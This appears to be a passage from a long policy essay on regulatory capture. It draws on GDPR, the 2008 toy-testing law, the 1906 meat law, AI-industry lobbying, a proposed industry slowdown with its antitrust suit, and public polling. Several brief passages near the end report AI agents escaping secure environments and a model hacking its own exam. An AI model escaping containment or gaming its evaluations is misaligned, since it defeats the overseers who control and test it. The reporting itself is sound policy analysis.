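A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose every maker of AI agents keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, and a new rule then requires each of them, whatever its size, to spend $2 million a year on compliance.

| Annual revenue | Compliance bill as a share of revenue | Profit before the rule | Profit after the rule |
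|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | $1 million | −$1 million |
| $20 million | 10% | $2 million | $0 |
| $500 million | 0.4% | $50 million | $48 million |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | $5,000 million | $4,998 million |

Suppose twenty of the smallest companies, with combined sales of $200 million a year, then leave the market. If the largest company wins half of that business at its usual 10% margin, it earns an extra $10 million and pays $2 million for compliance. It gains overall as long as it picks up more than $20 million of their sales.

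Legislators often respond by exempting small companies. If this rule applied only to companies with revenue of at least $20 million, the twenty companies would survive. But a company that grew from just below the threshold to exactly $20 million would see its annual profit fall from nearly $2 million to zero, and it would need $40 million in revenue to make $2 million again. Many owners would prefer to stay small, so the largest company would still face fewer serious challengers. Phasing in the duties as companies grow would reduce this problem.

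Exempting small companies from a rule also removes whatever protection the rule gave the public from them. The loss grows with the harm a small company can do, and is serious if its product can do as much damage as a large company's.

### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

Researchers have studied these effects closely since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Their work is evidence only about how compliance costs affect competition, because the law did not follow an accident.

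Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new apps. Some of the apps that left may have made money from personal data in ways the law was meant to stop, so their exit may have been partly a benefit. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which ones would have become popular.

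Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. Both overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but concentration remained higher among advertising suppliers.

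The exits fit the fixed-cost explanation. The websites' behaviour suggests another cause, since websites worried about liability for their suppliers may trust well-known ones more. Neither study shows that Google or Facebook wanted the law, and without that evidence the case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

### Lead paint and the toy-safety law

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price issued six recalls covering more than 2 million toys because of lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Several dozen other companies also recalled products. In *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* (2011), Adler, a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), counts hundreds of recalls of children's products in 2007 and 2008, and mentions a child who died after swallowing magnets from a toy.

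The *New York Times* reported in September 2007 that the largest toy makers were asking the federal government to require safety testing. They had an obvious motive, since frightened parents were about to shop for Christmas.

The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act became law in August 2008. It set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, which soften plastic, and required makers of products for children aged 12 and under to have them tested by an independent laboratory before sale. Adler writes that Congress was concerned because children cannot protect themselves and even careful parents may not notice a hazard such as lead. He contrasts the new system, which tries to prevent harm, with the old one, which relied on recalls.

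The law allowed one exception, which let a company use its own laboratory if the commission agreed that a "firewall" protected the staff from pressure to pass a dangerous product. According to Claims Journal (2009), Mattel pushed hard for this provision and spent more than $1 million on lobbying in 2008. In summer 2009 the commission approved seven Mattel laboratories, the first to get this status, by three votes to none and without a press release. Earlier that summer Mattel had agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for breaking the ban on lead paint.

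In April 2010, the commission approved two more Mattel laboratories and one each from two other companies. That brought the total to 11, according to the CPSC, and nine of them were Mattel's.

*Mattel can use own labs for safety tests* (Kerr, 2010) quotes Jill Chuckas, who made baby products at home in Connecticut, complaining that Mattel's laboratories were "the ones that didn't catch the problems to begin with." It also reports Mattel's reply that outside vendors caused the 2007 failures. Both claims can be true, because a laboratory can miss bad paint that a vendor used.

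Company laboratories can be defended on safety grounds. Mattel said that having testers a few feet from its production lines let it test more than any other toy company. Even one of its critics, Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health, accepted that on-site laboratories might catch problems sooner, according to California Apparel News' *CPSIA Testing in Focus, Exemptions for In-House Labs*, but he worried that the commission lacked the resources to supervise them. Product Safety Letter later reported that a commissioner was concerned that the agency could check a firewall only by reading the company's documents, although the bodies that accredit laboratories review them more thoroughly.

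### What testing cost small toy makers

Testing costs depend mainly on how many different products a company sells, not on how many units of each. The commission's rule, published in the Federal Register (2011), puts a typical lead test at $50 to more than $100 in the United States and as little as $20 in China. The total rises when every part needs a test. A furniture maker said that one youth bed might need 29 lead tests, or $1,450, and a maker of metal toys put the cost of testing one unit at $3,700.

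Of the 705 American makers of dolls, toys and games in 2008, 694 were small companies with fewer than 500 employees. The commission acknowledged that some small businesses might stop making children's products.

The rule gave large companies a further advantage. A maker with no other testing programme had to send samples to an outside laboratory at least once a year, while one with its own accredited laboratory had to do so only once every three years, even if that laboratory had no firewall approval. The commission wrote that this option would mostly benefit larger manufacturers and might make smaller ones less competitive.

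Congress had already provided some relief in August 2011, and the House approved it by 421 votes to 2. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 112-28* (2011) required the commission to find easier tests for "small batch" manufacturers, or to exempt them if it could not. The relief applied to companies that had sold no more than $1 million of consumer products in the previous year, and only to products of which they had made no more than 7,500 units. It did not cover tests for small parts, pacifiers, cribs or lead paint, the hazard behind the 2007 recalls, so a tiny company that painted its toys still needed an outside test for lead.

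About 2,300 businesses registered for the relief in 2019, but CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations* (2021) found that testing was still a significant burden for many small companies. Many were too large to qualify, though small by the government's usual standards. A separate change helped more of them by letting manufacturers test a paint or a part once and use the result for every product that contained it. A maker of about 1,000 wooden toys and gifts said that, as a result, a round of testing cost it about $50,000 instead of the $1 million it had expected. It had still dropped many products with low sales because of testing costs rather than safety problems.

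### Did Mattel capture the law?

Mattel's part in winning the exception for company laboratories is well documented. It lobbied for the provision and was the first to benefit. Critics can show that the exception gave Mattel a cost advantage, but it is much less clear that it harmed the public by making toys less safe. The best evidence would be a comparison of how often company and independent laboratories miss dangerous toys, which critics do not have.

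The testing requirement is harder to call capture. Large toy makers asked for compulsory testing, but so did many people who only wanted safe toys, so this is a good example of Yandle's alliance. The commission counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 financial year and 34 in 2011, and recalls involving lead fell from 19 to 4. Much of the decline came before the commission enforced all the testing rules, so the new lead limits and retailers' own demands for tests probably explain part of it.

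The burden on small makers looks more like neglect than a plan to drive them out, though the result was the same for a company that closed in 2009. Reason's *Plastic Politics* says most small toy makers did not know the law was coming until it was too late. Almost every member of the House voted to help them three years after the law passed, which would be hard to explain if Congress had wanted them gone.

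### The Meat Inspection Act of 1906

Historians have argued for decades about whether large companies wanted America's first major food-safety laws. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, published in February 1906, described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants. President Theodore Roosevelt sent two investigators, who confirmed much of what Sinclair had written. Meat sales fell, and Roosevelt signed the Meat Inspection Act on June 30. The act required federal inspection of meat sold across state lines or abroad and set cleanliness standards for the plants that produced it.

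In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the largest packers were "warm friends of regulation", especially when it mainly affected their small competitors. European governments had restricted American pork since around 1880 over fears of disease, and the big packers needed a government certificate to win those customers back. Federal inspection began in 1891 partly to provide it. Upton Sinclair agreed that inspection served the packers. He had written *The Jungle* to win sympathy for their workers, and complained that the public reacted to what it revealed about their food instead.

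Other historians put more weight on the packers' resistance. John Braeman (1964) treated the act as a victory for Roosevelt and Senator Albert Beveridge, who had written the inspection proposal. The packers and their allies in the House fought Beveridge's plan to charge companies for each animal inspected and to require dates on cans. They won on both points, and taxpayers paid $3 million a year for inspection.

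The economist Gary Libecap (1992) found an earlier case in which small companies asked for protection. In the 1880s, local slaughterhouses were losing customers to cheap beef that arrived from Chicago in refrigerated railway cars, so they spread the claim that it came from diseased cattle. The Chicago packers then had reason to welcome inspectors who could vouch for their beef.

These accounts can be reconciled. By June 1906 the large packers needed something to restore confidence in their meat, but they wanted someone else to pay for it. They could sincerely support inspection while opposing the terms Beveridge proposed.

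The missing dates are the best evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because the packers fought to remove them and they would have told buyers how old the meat was. The decision to make taxpayers pay also served the packers, but it spared their small competitors the same charge, so it gave the packers little advantage over them. The cleanliness standards gave the packers more of an advantage, since rebuilding a small plant costs more for each animal it handles. But the law did not cover butchers who sold only within their own state, and Congress did not require the states to match federal standards until 1967.

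### Why accidents help companies that want to shape rules

Legislators have little time to write rules after an accident. Large companies employ lobbyists all year and can comment on a draft within days, while small companies may not hear about a bill until it has passed, as happened to many toy makers. Scattered businesses need months to form an association, and by then the main decisions may be final.

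Legislators also need technical advice, and the company at fault can often give the most. Mattel had run its own laboratories for about 25 years, so it could describe in detail how a company laboratory should work. Officials who refused to talk to Mattel would have known less about testing toys.

The public wants to see that the government has acted. A law that requires independent tests for every toy is easy to understand and praise, but very few people read its details, such as the rules on who may own the testing laboratories.

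But public anger also makes it dangerous for a politician to be seen helping the company at fault. Peltzman's theory suggests that politicians value the public's support more while people are paying attention, so the main provisions of a law would probably favour the public. Companies would probably do better in clauses that few people notice, and later, when officials apply the law. The toy case fits this pattern, since the commission approved Mattel's laboratories a year after the law passed. The meat case fits less well, because the packers won their main concessions within weeks, while the scandal was still in the news.

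Some scholars conclude that governments should rarely make special rules for a new technology. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that people repeatedly greet inventions with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that these laws protect established companies. He prefers existing general laws, such as those that let people sue for harm. General laws have no special clauses for a company to shape. But they work badly when victims cannot tell who hurt them. A child with lead poisoning may have no symptoms for years, and the parents would then have to prove which toy, if any, was responsible.

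### Weakening or delaying rules

Companies can also capture a regulator to get less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and think it explains more of the recent complaints about capture than rules that keep out competitors do. Congressional investigators made this kind of charge about the FAA's decision to let Boeing do part of the certification work on its own 737 MAX.

Companies can agree more easily on seeking looser rules than on seeking barriers to new competitors, because looser rules can save all of them money, while a barrier helps some and hurts others. They can also weaken a rule without changing its text, by persuading an agency to inspect less often or to read its powers narrowly. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Those rulings weakened regulation,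 but they would count as capture only if the banks had worked to bring them about.

Delay can be worth as much to a company as a weaker rule. Congress gave the commission 15 months to write its toy-testing rule, but the commission took 38, largely because businesses asked for more flexibility, according to Adler. If the bank audit produced a net gain of $70 million a year, the same 23-month delay would cost the public about $134 million.

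The delay over toys was also useful, because while the commission was writing the testing rule, it adopted suggestions to let suppliers test and certify paints and parts. That change saved the wooden-toy maker about 95 percent of its expected bill. A company that asks for more time may therefore be trying to avoid a rule or to make it workable, and often it is trying to do both.

The usual remedy for a weakened rule is to restore it, but a rule that keeps out competitors may need to be narrowed or repealed. Someone who assumes that all capture produces too much regulation will propose repeal in both cases. If companies have already persuaded an agency to stop enforcing a safety rule, repealing it would give them the rest of what they wanted.

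## Industry influence on AI rules

Critics accuse AI companies of both kinds of capture. Some say the leading companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win rules that smaller competitors cannot meet. Others say the industry mostly spends its money on preventing or weakening rules. Both accusations have to pass Carpenter and Moss's three-step test.

### What policy experts reported in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues published the first systematic study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, in 2024. In January and February of that year they held 17 interviews with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Interviewees looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and picked the ones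 they thought mattered most for AI.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research on AI |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
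| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Only four experts called donations and gifts an important channel of industry influence, though more might do so now that AI companies and investors have put large sums into elections.

The interviews also show how hard it is to define the public interest, which is the first step of the test. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, and preventing harm was the only one that came up in most interviews. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about privacy can disagree about whether the industry has captured a law.

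Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They were mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said AI companies did not yet have successful enough products to protect, which is no longer true. The other said regulatory barriers are irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars, because that cost already keeps most competitors out. The third, a former congressional staffer, thought a large company might want its existing practices written into law. It would then pay nothing extra, while its competitors would have to catch up.

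Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random and asked only about harmful influence, so the study cannot show how often a company's advice improved a rule. The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The United States also had very little AI law to change in early 2024.

### Counting influence in articles and public comments

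*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or self-serving readings of existing laws, such as those on copyright and antitrust. The usual justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it occurs. They define a mechanism of capture broadly. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law without influencing what the law is, so many such instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test.

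*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested a more specific worry, that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. American agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before finalizing it. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, and extracted the sources each one cited.

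Businesses supplied less evidence than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Many organisations cited their own work, but 38 of them made 55 percent of these self-citations. Of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

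Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. Their result is weaker evidence about other channels. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may be leaving the detailed arguments to their trade associations. Companies that can meet officials in private also have less need to persuade them in writing. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Citations also do not measure influence, and many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule that researchers could compare with the comments.

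### Safety research as a reason to delay rules

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety research itself to avoid binding rules. Its main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of ability, and they describe these tests as rigorous enough to support that promise. But when legislators propose a law, the same companies say the science of testing is too young. In a 2024 letter to California about SB 1047, a safety bill, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the young state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had made a similar argument to the federal government in 2023.

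These positions can be consistent, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's own precautions but change too fast to be written into a statute. Yew and Judge say that officials come to see voluntary testing as a substitute for law. They do not claim that the tests are useless or that companies are insincere about safety.

One sign of a company's sincerity is whether it accepts a law that requires testing without prescribing the tests. Anthropic did so in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their own safety plans and report serious incidents. The industry was less accepting of SB 1047, a bill that covered only the most expensive models and that the governor vetoed. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes large parts of the industry fighting it as hard as they could after cooperating with the government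 on voluntary testing. Anthropic criticised early versions but eventually judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

### The licensing debate

The charge that AI companies exaggerate danger to keep out competitors became common after May 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. OpenAI already had one of the most capable models in the world, so critics suspected that it wanted to stop others from catching up.

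OpenAI replied that small companies would not need a licence. A week after the hearing, it wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits. This answers only part of the criticism, because a company that wanted to overtake OpenAI would have to cross the threshold, and would then need permission from an agency that had learned much of what it knew from OpenAI.

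Licensing can also be harder on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a licence requires a developer to monitor its users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can do both, but one that has released the weights can do neither, however much it spends. Such a rule would help companies with closed models, but it might also be sensible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, since nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

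Metcalf argued in a 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society* that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture by powerful established companies, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that summarises work on AI risk. R Street Institute applies Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists, in which businesses that stand to profit and moral campaigners support the same rules, and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Both arguments explain why capture could happen, but neither shows that it has. Advocates may also be right about a danger even when companies benefit from their warnings, as fossil-fuel companies gained from the fear of nuclear accidents although accidents such as the Chernobyl explosion did occur.

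In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that California's SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements, and that Anthropic had supported this exemption.

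The exemption is a strong answer to the charge about start-ups. Anthropic could still have hoped to burden a large rival that took fewer precautions, but SB 53 requires little that the other leading companies were not already doing. The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a technology investor, and Yann LeCun, one of the loudest critics in 2023, was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving away open-weight models. Wei and colleagues list LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among those whose accusations of capture seemed to serve their own interests.

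The licensing charge fails Carpenter and Moss's test because Congress never created the agency, so policy did not shift towards the industry. Altman also changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI was much larger by then and could have afforded a licence more easily, so it would have had more reason to support licensing if it wanted to shut out competitors. But Altman may have supported licensing when it was unlikely to happen and turned against it once he thought it might.

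In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He says they have more often found ways to benefit from existing rules, as Amazon did with antitrust law. Ball offers this as an observation and does not count cases. One possible exception is Facebook's 2021 proposal that online platforms should earn legal immunity by running systems to find illegal content. Facebook already had such systems, though its proposal allowed for lighter requirements on smaller platforms.

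Ball is more worried about capture by other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have reasons to fear competition from AI, and a single AI regulator would give them one office to lobby. They could ask it, for example, to require a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with their work. Such a rule might prevent some bad legal or medical advice, but it would also protect the professionals' incomes and hurt AI companies.

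He also warns that thresholds based on a model's characteristics can eventually cover small companies, because today's most advanced model will soon be ordinary. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million now will cost $25 million in four years. A threshold set in computing operations would then cover many more developers. A threshold set in dollars or company revenue would avoid this, but it might miss a cheap, dangerous model.

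### Spending against regulation

More evidence supports the other charge, that the industry mainly tries to prevent or weaken rules. Google asked legislators to leave open-source software out of the EU AI Act, and Yew and Judge note that the final law exempts much of it. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a French AI company. According to Wei and colleagues, he then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from the law's requirements. This lobbying is good evidence of intent, but the result was mixed. The Act kept its duties for developers of general-purpose models and made some of those duties lighter for open-source models.

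In the United States, the biggest fight has been over state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from them. The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that spring, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning such laws, but a president cannot repeal them.

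Companies reasonably complain about having to follow fifty different sets of state rules, which small companies are least able to do. A federal law that replaced state rules with equally strong national ones would solve this problem with little loss of safety. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would also lower compliance costs, but it would remove the protections. Whether a company supports the first option is therefore a fair test of what it wants. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

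The industry has also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Meta set up its own campaign groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

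Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly in the November elections, unlike the pro-safety groups. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely as a result, though a bill would still need President Trump's signature. The results show that money could not reliably win these races, but it can still influence politicians if legislators avoid sponsoring a bill for fear of millions of dollars of hostile advertising. That effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills that legislators decided not to write.

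Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, also paid for part of the pro-safety campaign through its donation, so the dispute did not simply set industry against safety advocates. Sacks could present the donation as more evidence of a regulatory capture strategy. Anthropic could answer that it would be odd to spend $20 million on stricter rules for itself when it could have joined its competitors in opposing them. The donation alone cannot settle the matter, because a company might have made it either out of sincere concern for safety or as part of a capture strategy.

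The second charge meets the test better than the first. Companies openly sought weaker rules and in some cases got them, although they were not the only cause. The Trump administration had its own reason to oppose state laws, its fear of losing to China. The weak point is the definition of the public interest, because anyone who believes early regulation would do more harm than good will see the same lobbying as serving the public.

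### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

The summer's breaches led some people in the industry to ask for an agreement to slow down. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. On September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down and put more effort into safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with him that day.

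American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei also asked the government for a narrow waiver to let the companies discuss safety. He suggested that the government could mediate the talks "or at least enable" them without taking part (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman held that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

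On September 18, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but he thinks private agreements between powerful companies make that more likely.

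The plaintiffs have to prove there was an agreement. Four executives who publicly endorse the same idea on the same day may have coordinated, or they may share an opinion. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult if the companies went on releasing models as before.

A company can slow down alone. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure environment. But a company that pauses for long risks losing customers to competitors that carry on, and the danger from those competitors remains. This is the best argument for allowing some kind of agreement.

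### When an agreement reduces risk and when it restrains competition

An agreement between AI companies to delay new models can both harm subscribers and reduce the risk of an accident. Suppose four companies delay their next models by six months. A hundred million subscribers each lose $5 of value a month, or $3 billion over the six months, and the companies save $2 billion on training. If the companies spend half of the savings on safety work, the chance of an accident that would cost $1 trillion falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, which reduces the expected loss by $6 billion. If they do no safety work, the chance stays at 1 percent.

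| | Delay with safety work | Delay without safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $6 billion | $0 |
| Effect on subscribers' service | −$3 billion | −$3 billion |
| Effect on the companies | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Total | $4 billion | −$1 billion |

Subscribers are right to complain about their service during a slowdown whether or not the companies use the time for safety work, although the public benefits if they do. The companies profit either way, and they make more if they skip the safety work. Their enthusiasm for a slowdown is therefore not evidence that it would make anyone safer, and someone has to check how they use the time.

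American courts have been reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that barred its members from competing on price on the grounds that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Court said that antitrust law does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. An agreement to build AI more slowly because racing is dangerous looks uncomfortably similar to the society's ban.

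Cooperation between companies that appears to serve the public can hide collusion, as a case against carmakers suggests. In the 1950s, carmakers agreed to share their patents and research on controlling exhaust fumes. The US government sued them in 1969, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. They settled the case that year without admitting the allegation.

Several features would help to distinguish a useful AI agreement from a harmful one:

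| Feature | More likely to reduce risk | More likely to restrain competition |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | A specific danger, such as training agents without secure containment | Prices, launch dates or total spending |
| Who checks it | Outside inspectors with access to the companies' systems | The companies themselves |
| When it ends | When the companies meet a published safety standard | When they decide to end it |
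| What they share | Test results and security flaws | Product plans and prices |
| How it treats newcomers | They can compete if they meet the same standard | They need the established companies' approval |

These features can conflict, because inspectors who confirm that a company has paused a training run also learn something about its next product. Ball suggests using an intermediary that all the companies trust, because direct exchanges of safety information could lead to antitrust investigations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already does some of this under an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025. Companies can sensibly use an industry body to share information about security flaws, but it would be a poor judge of whether its members had kept a promise to slow down.

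In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of those who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a useful precedent in 2014, when they said that companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, provided they did not use it to discuss prices or business plans. A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement.

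Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results, which supports Altman's view that such work can start now. It would be less useful for an agreement to delay new models, because it does not bind courts or stop subscribers from suing. Congress could exempt such an agreement, with an expiry date and outside inspection, or require every large developer to meet the same safety conditions. That requirement would remove the need for a private agreement, and the plaintiffs say they would not object to companies asking for it.

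### How the public reads the industry's proposals

Many Americans are suspicious of rules that AI companies propose for themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, a week after the order against Anthropic. Forty-three percent thought the companies' proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Fifteen percent saw both motives equally, and 33 percent did not know enough to say. The wording may have encouraged suspicion a little, because the first answer option included an explanation of how companies could shape rules in their favour, which few people would have thought of unprompted.

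The same people strongly supported measures that some of these companies had proposed. Eighty-nine percent wanted developers to publish safety test results, and the same share wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release. Eighty percent thought the federal government should be able to block a risky system. People can support a rule like publishing test results without trusting the company that suggested it, because outsiders can look at the results themselves.

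Distrust of the companies did not turn into confidence in the government. When asked who should generally have the final say if the two disagree about safety, 49 percent chose the government, 16 percent chose the companies, and 35 percent were unsure. On the dispute then in the news, 30 percent trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14 percent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 percent said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

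## How a poor response defeats targeted safety measures

A poor response can prevent the bank audit or cancel its benefits, even though the audit costs far less than a ban or a licensing law. Such a response can occupy the people who would carry out the audit, push users towards something riskier, discourage reports of failures, take tools away from defenders, leave rules that are hard to change, and make people doubt the next warning.

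### Limited time and few experts

Few officials understand a new technology well, and a broad measure can take up most of their time. Suppose the banking regulator has ten specialists in AI agents, who work a total of 2,200 days a year. Parliament bans agents but lets banks apply for exemptions. All 400 banks apply, and each application takes four days to assess, so the specialists spend 1,600 days on applications. Checking one bank's test systems for working passwords takes two days. The remaining 600 days are enough to check 300 banks. The other 100 go unchecked, even though nobody objects to the check.

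Something similar happened in the United States after September 11, when the government moved its disaster agency, FEMA, into a new department created mainly to prevent terrorism. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in July 2005 that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for local emergency services went to programmes focused on terrorism. A month later, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed more than 1,300 people. The grants explain only part of the failure to protect people, because the levees and evacuation plans were also poor, and some equipment bought for a terrorist attack is useful in a flood.

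Saunders points out in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* that in July 2026, just after the Hugging Face breach, federal AI officials were finishing a classified process for deciding which companies may use the most capable models. Such a process can keep a dangerous model away from the wrong people, but the breach involved OpenAI's own models, which it had every right to run. The process also did not settle who must report an escape, who investigates it or who pays for the damage.

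An executive order in June had already set the deadline, so the breach did not cause this mismatch. It is also hard to show that the same officials would otherwise have worked on containment. Attention to an incident can even lead a government to hire more experts.

### Moving to a riskier substitute

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener set out a way to analyse such side effects in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). They call the danger that officials want to reduce the target risk, and any danger that the remedy creates a countervailing risk. They then ask whether the new danger involves the same kind of harm and whether it falls on the same people. A ban on the bank's agents could create all four combinations:

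| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: clerks use unapproved agents, which freeze the same customers' accounts | Risk transfer: the agent's maker sells it to unregulated lenders, whose customers lose access to their money |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: clerks working by hand send customers' wages to the wrong accounts | Risk transformation: overworked clerks miss a fraud against people who bank elsewhere |

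Countries that kept older reactors running after Chernobyl mostly created a risk offset. The 1972 American ban on most uses of the insecticide DDT led to a risk transformation. DDT lingered in the environment and harmed birds. Many farmers replaced it with organophosphates, which break down faster but are much more likely to poison the farmworkers who handle them.

Graham and Wiener want officials to add up the target risk and the countervailing risks, then look for a remedy that reduces both. Officials often miss countervailing risks because another agency is responsible for them, or because the people who bear them have no voice in the decision.

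For AI, one possible substitute is a foreign model, especially an open-weight one, which nobody can withdraw once it is released. In late July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Saunders describes as the largest open-weight model published at the time. A preliminary assessment by American and British government testers found it much worse at hacking than the leading models. Anyone who switched to it from a restricted American model would have had a weaker tool with fewer controls.

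Withdrawing an American model makes less difference to criminals than people often assume. Suppose 100 criminals try to use the model and its filters stop 90 of them. Those 90 can already turn to an open-weight model. Withdrawal sends the other 10 there too, and if the open-weight model is less capable, they do less damage. The stronger argument about substitutes is that honest users lose a better-protected product and may put sensitive data into a worse one.

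### Stronger models kept inside the company

A developer can also respond to restrictions on releasing a model by using it only internally. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

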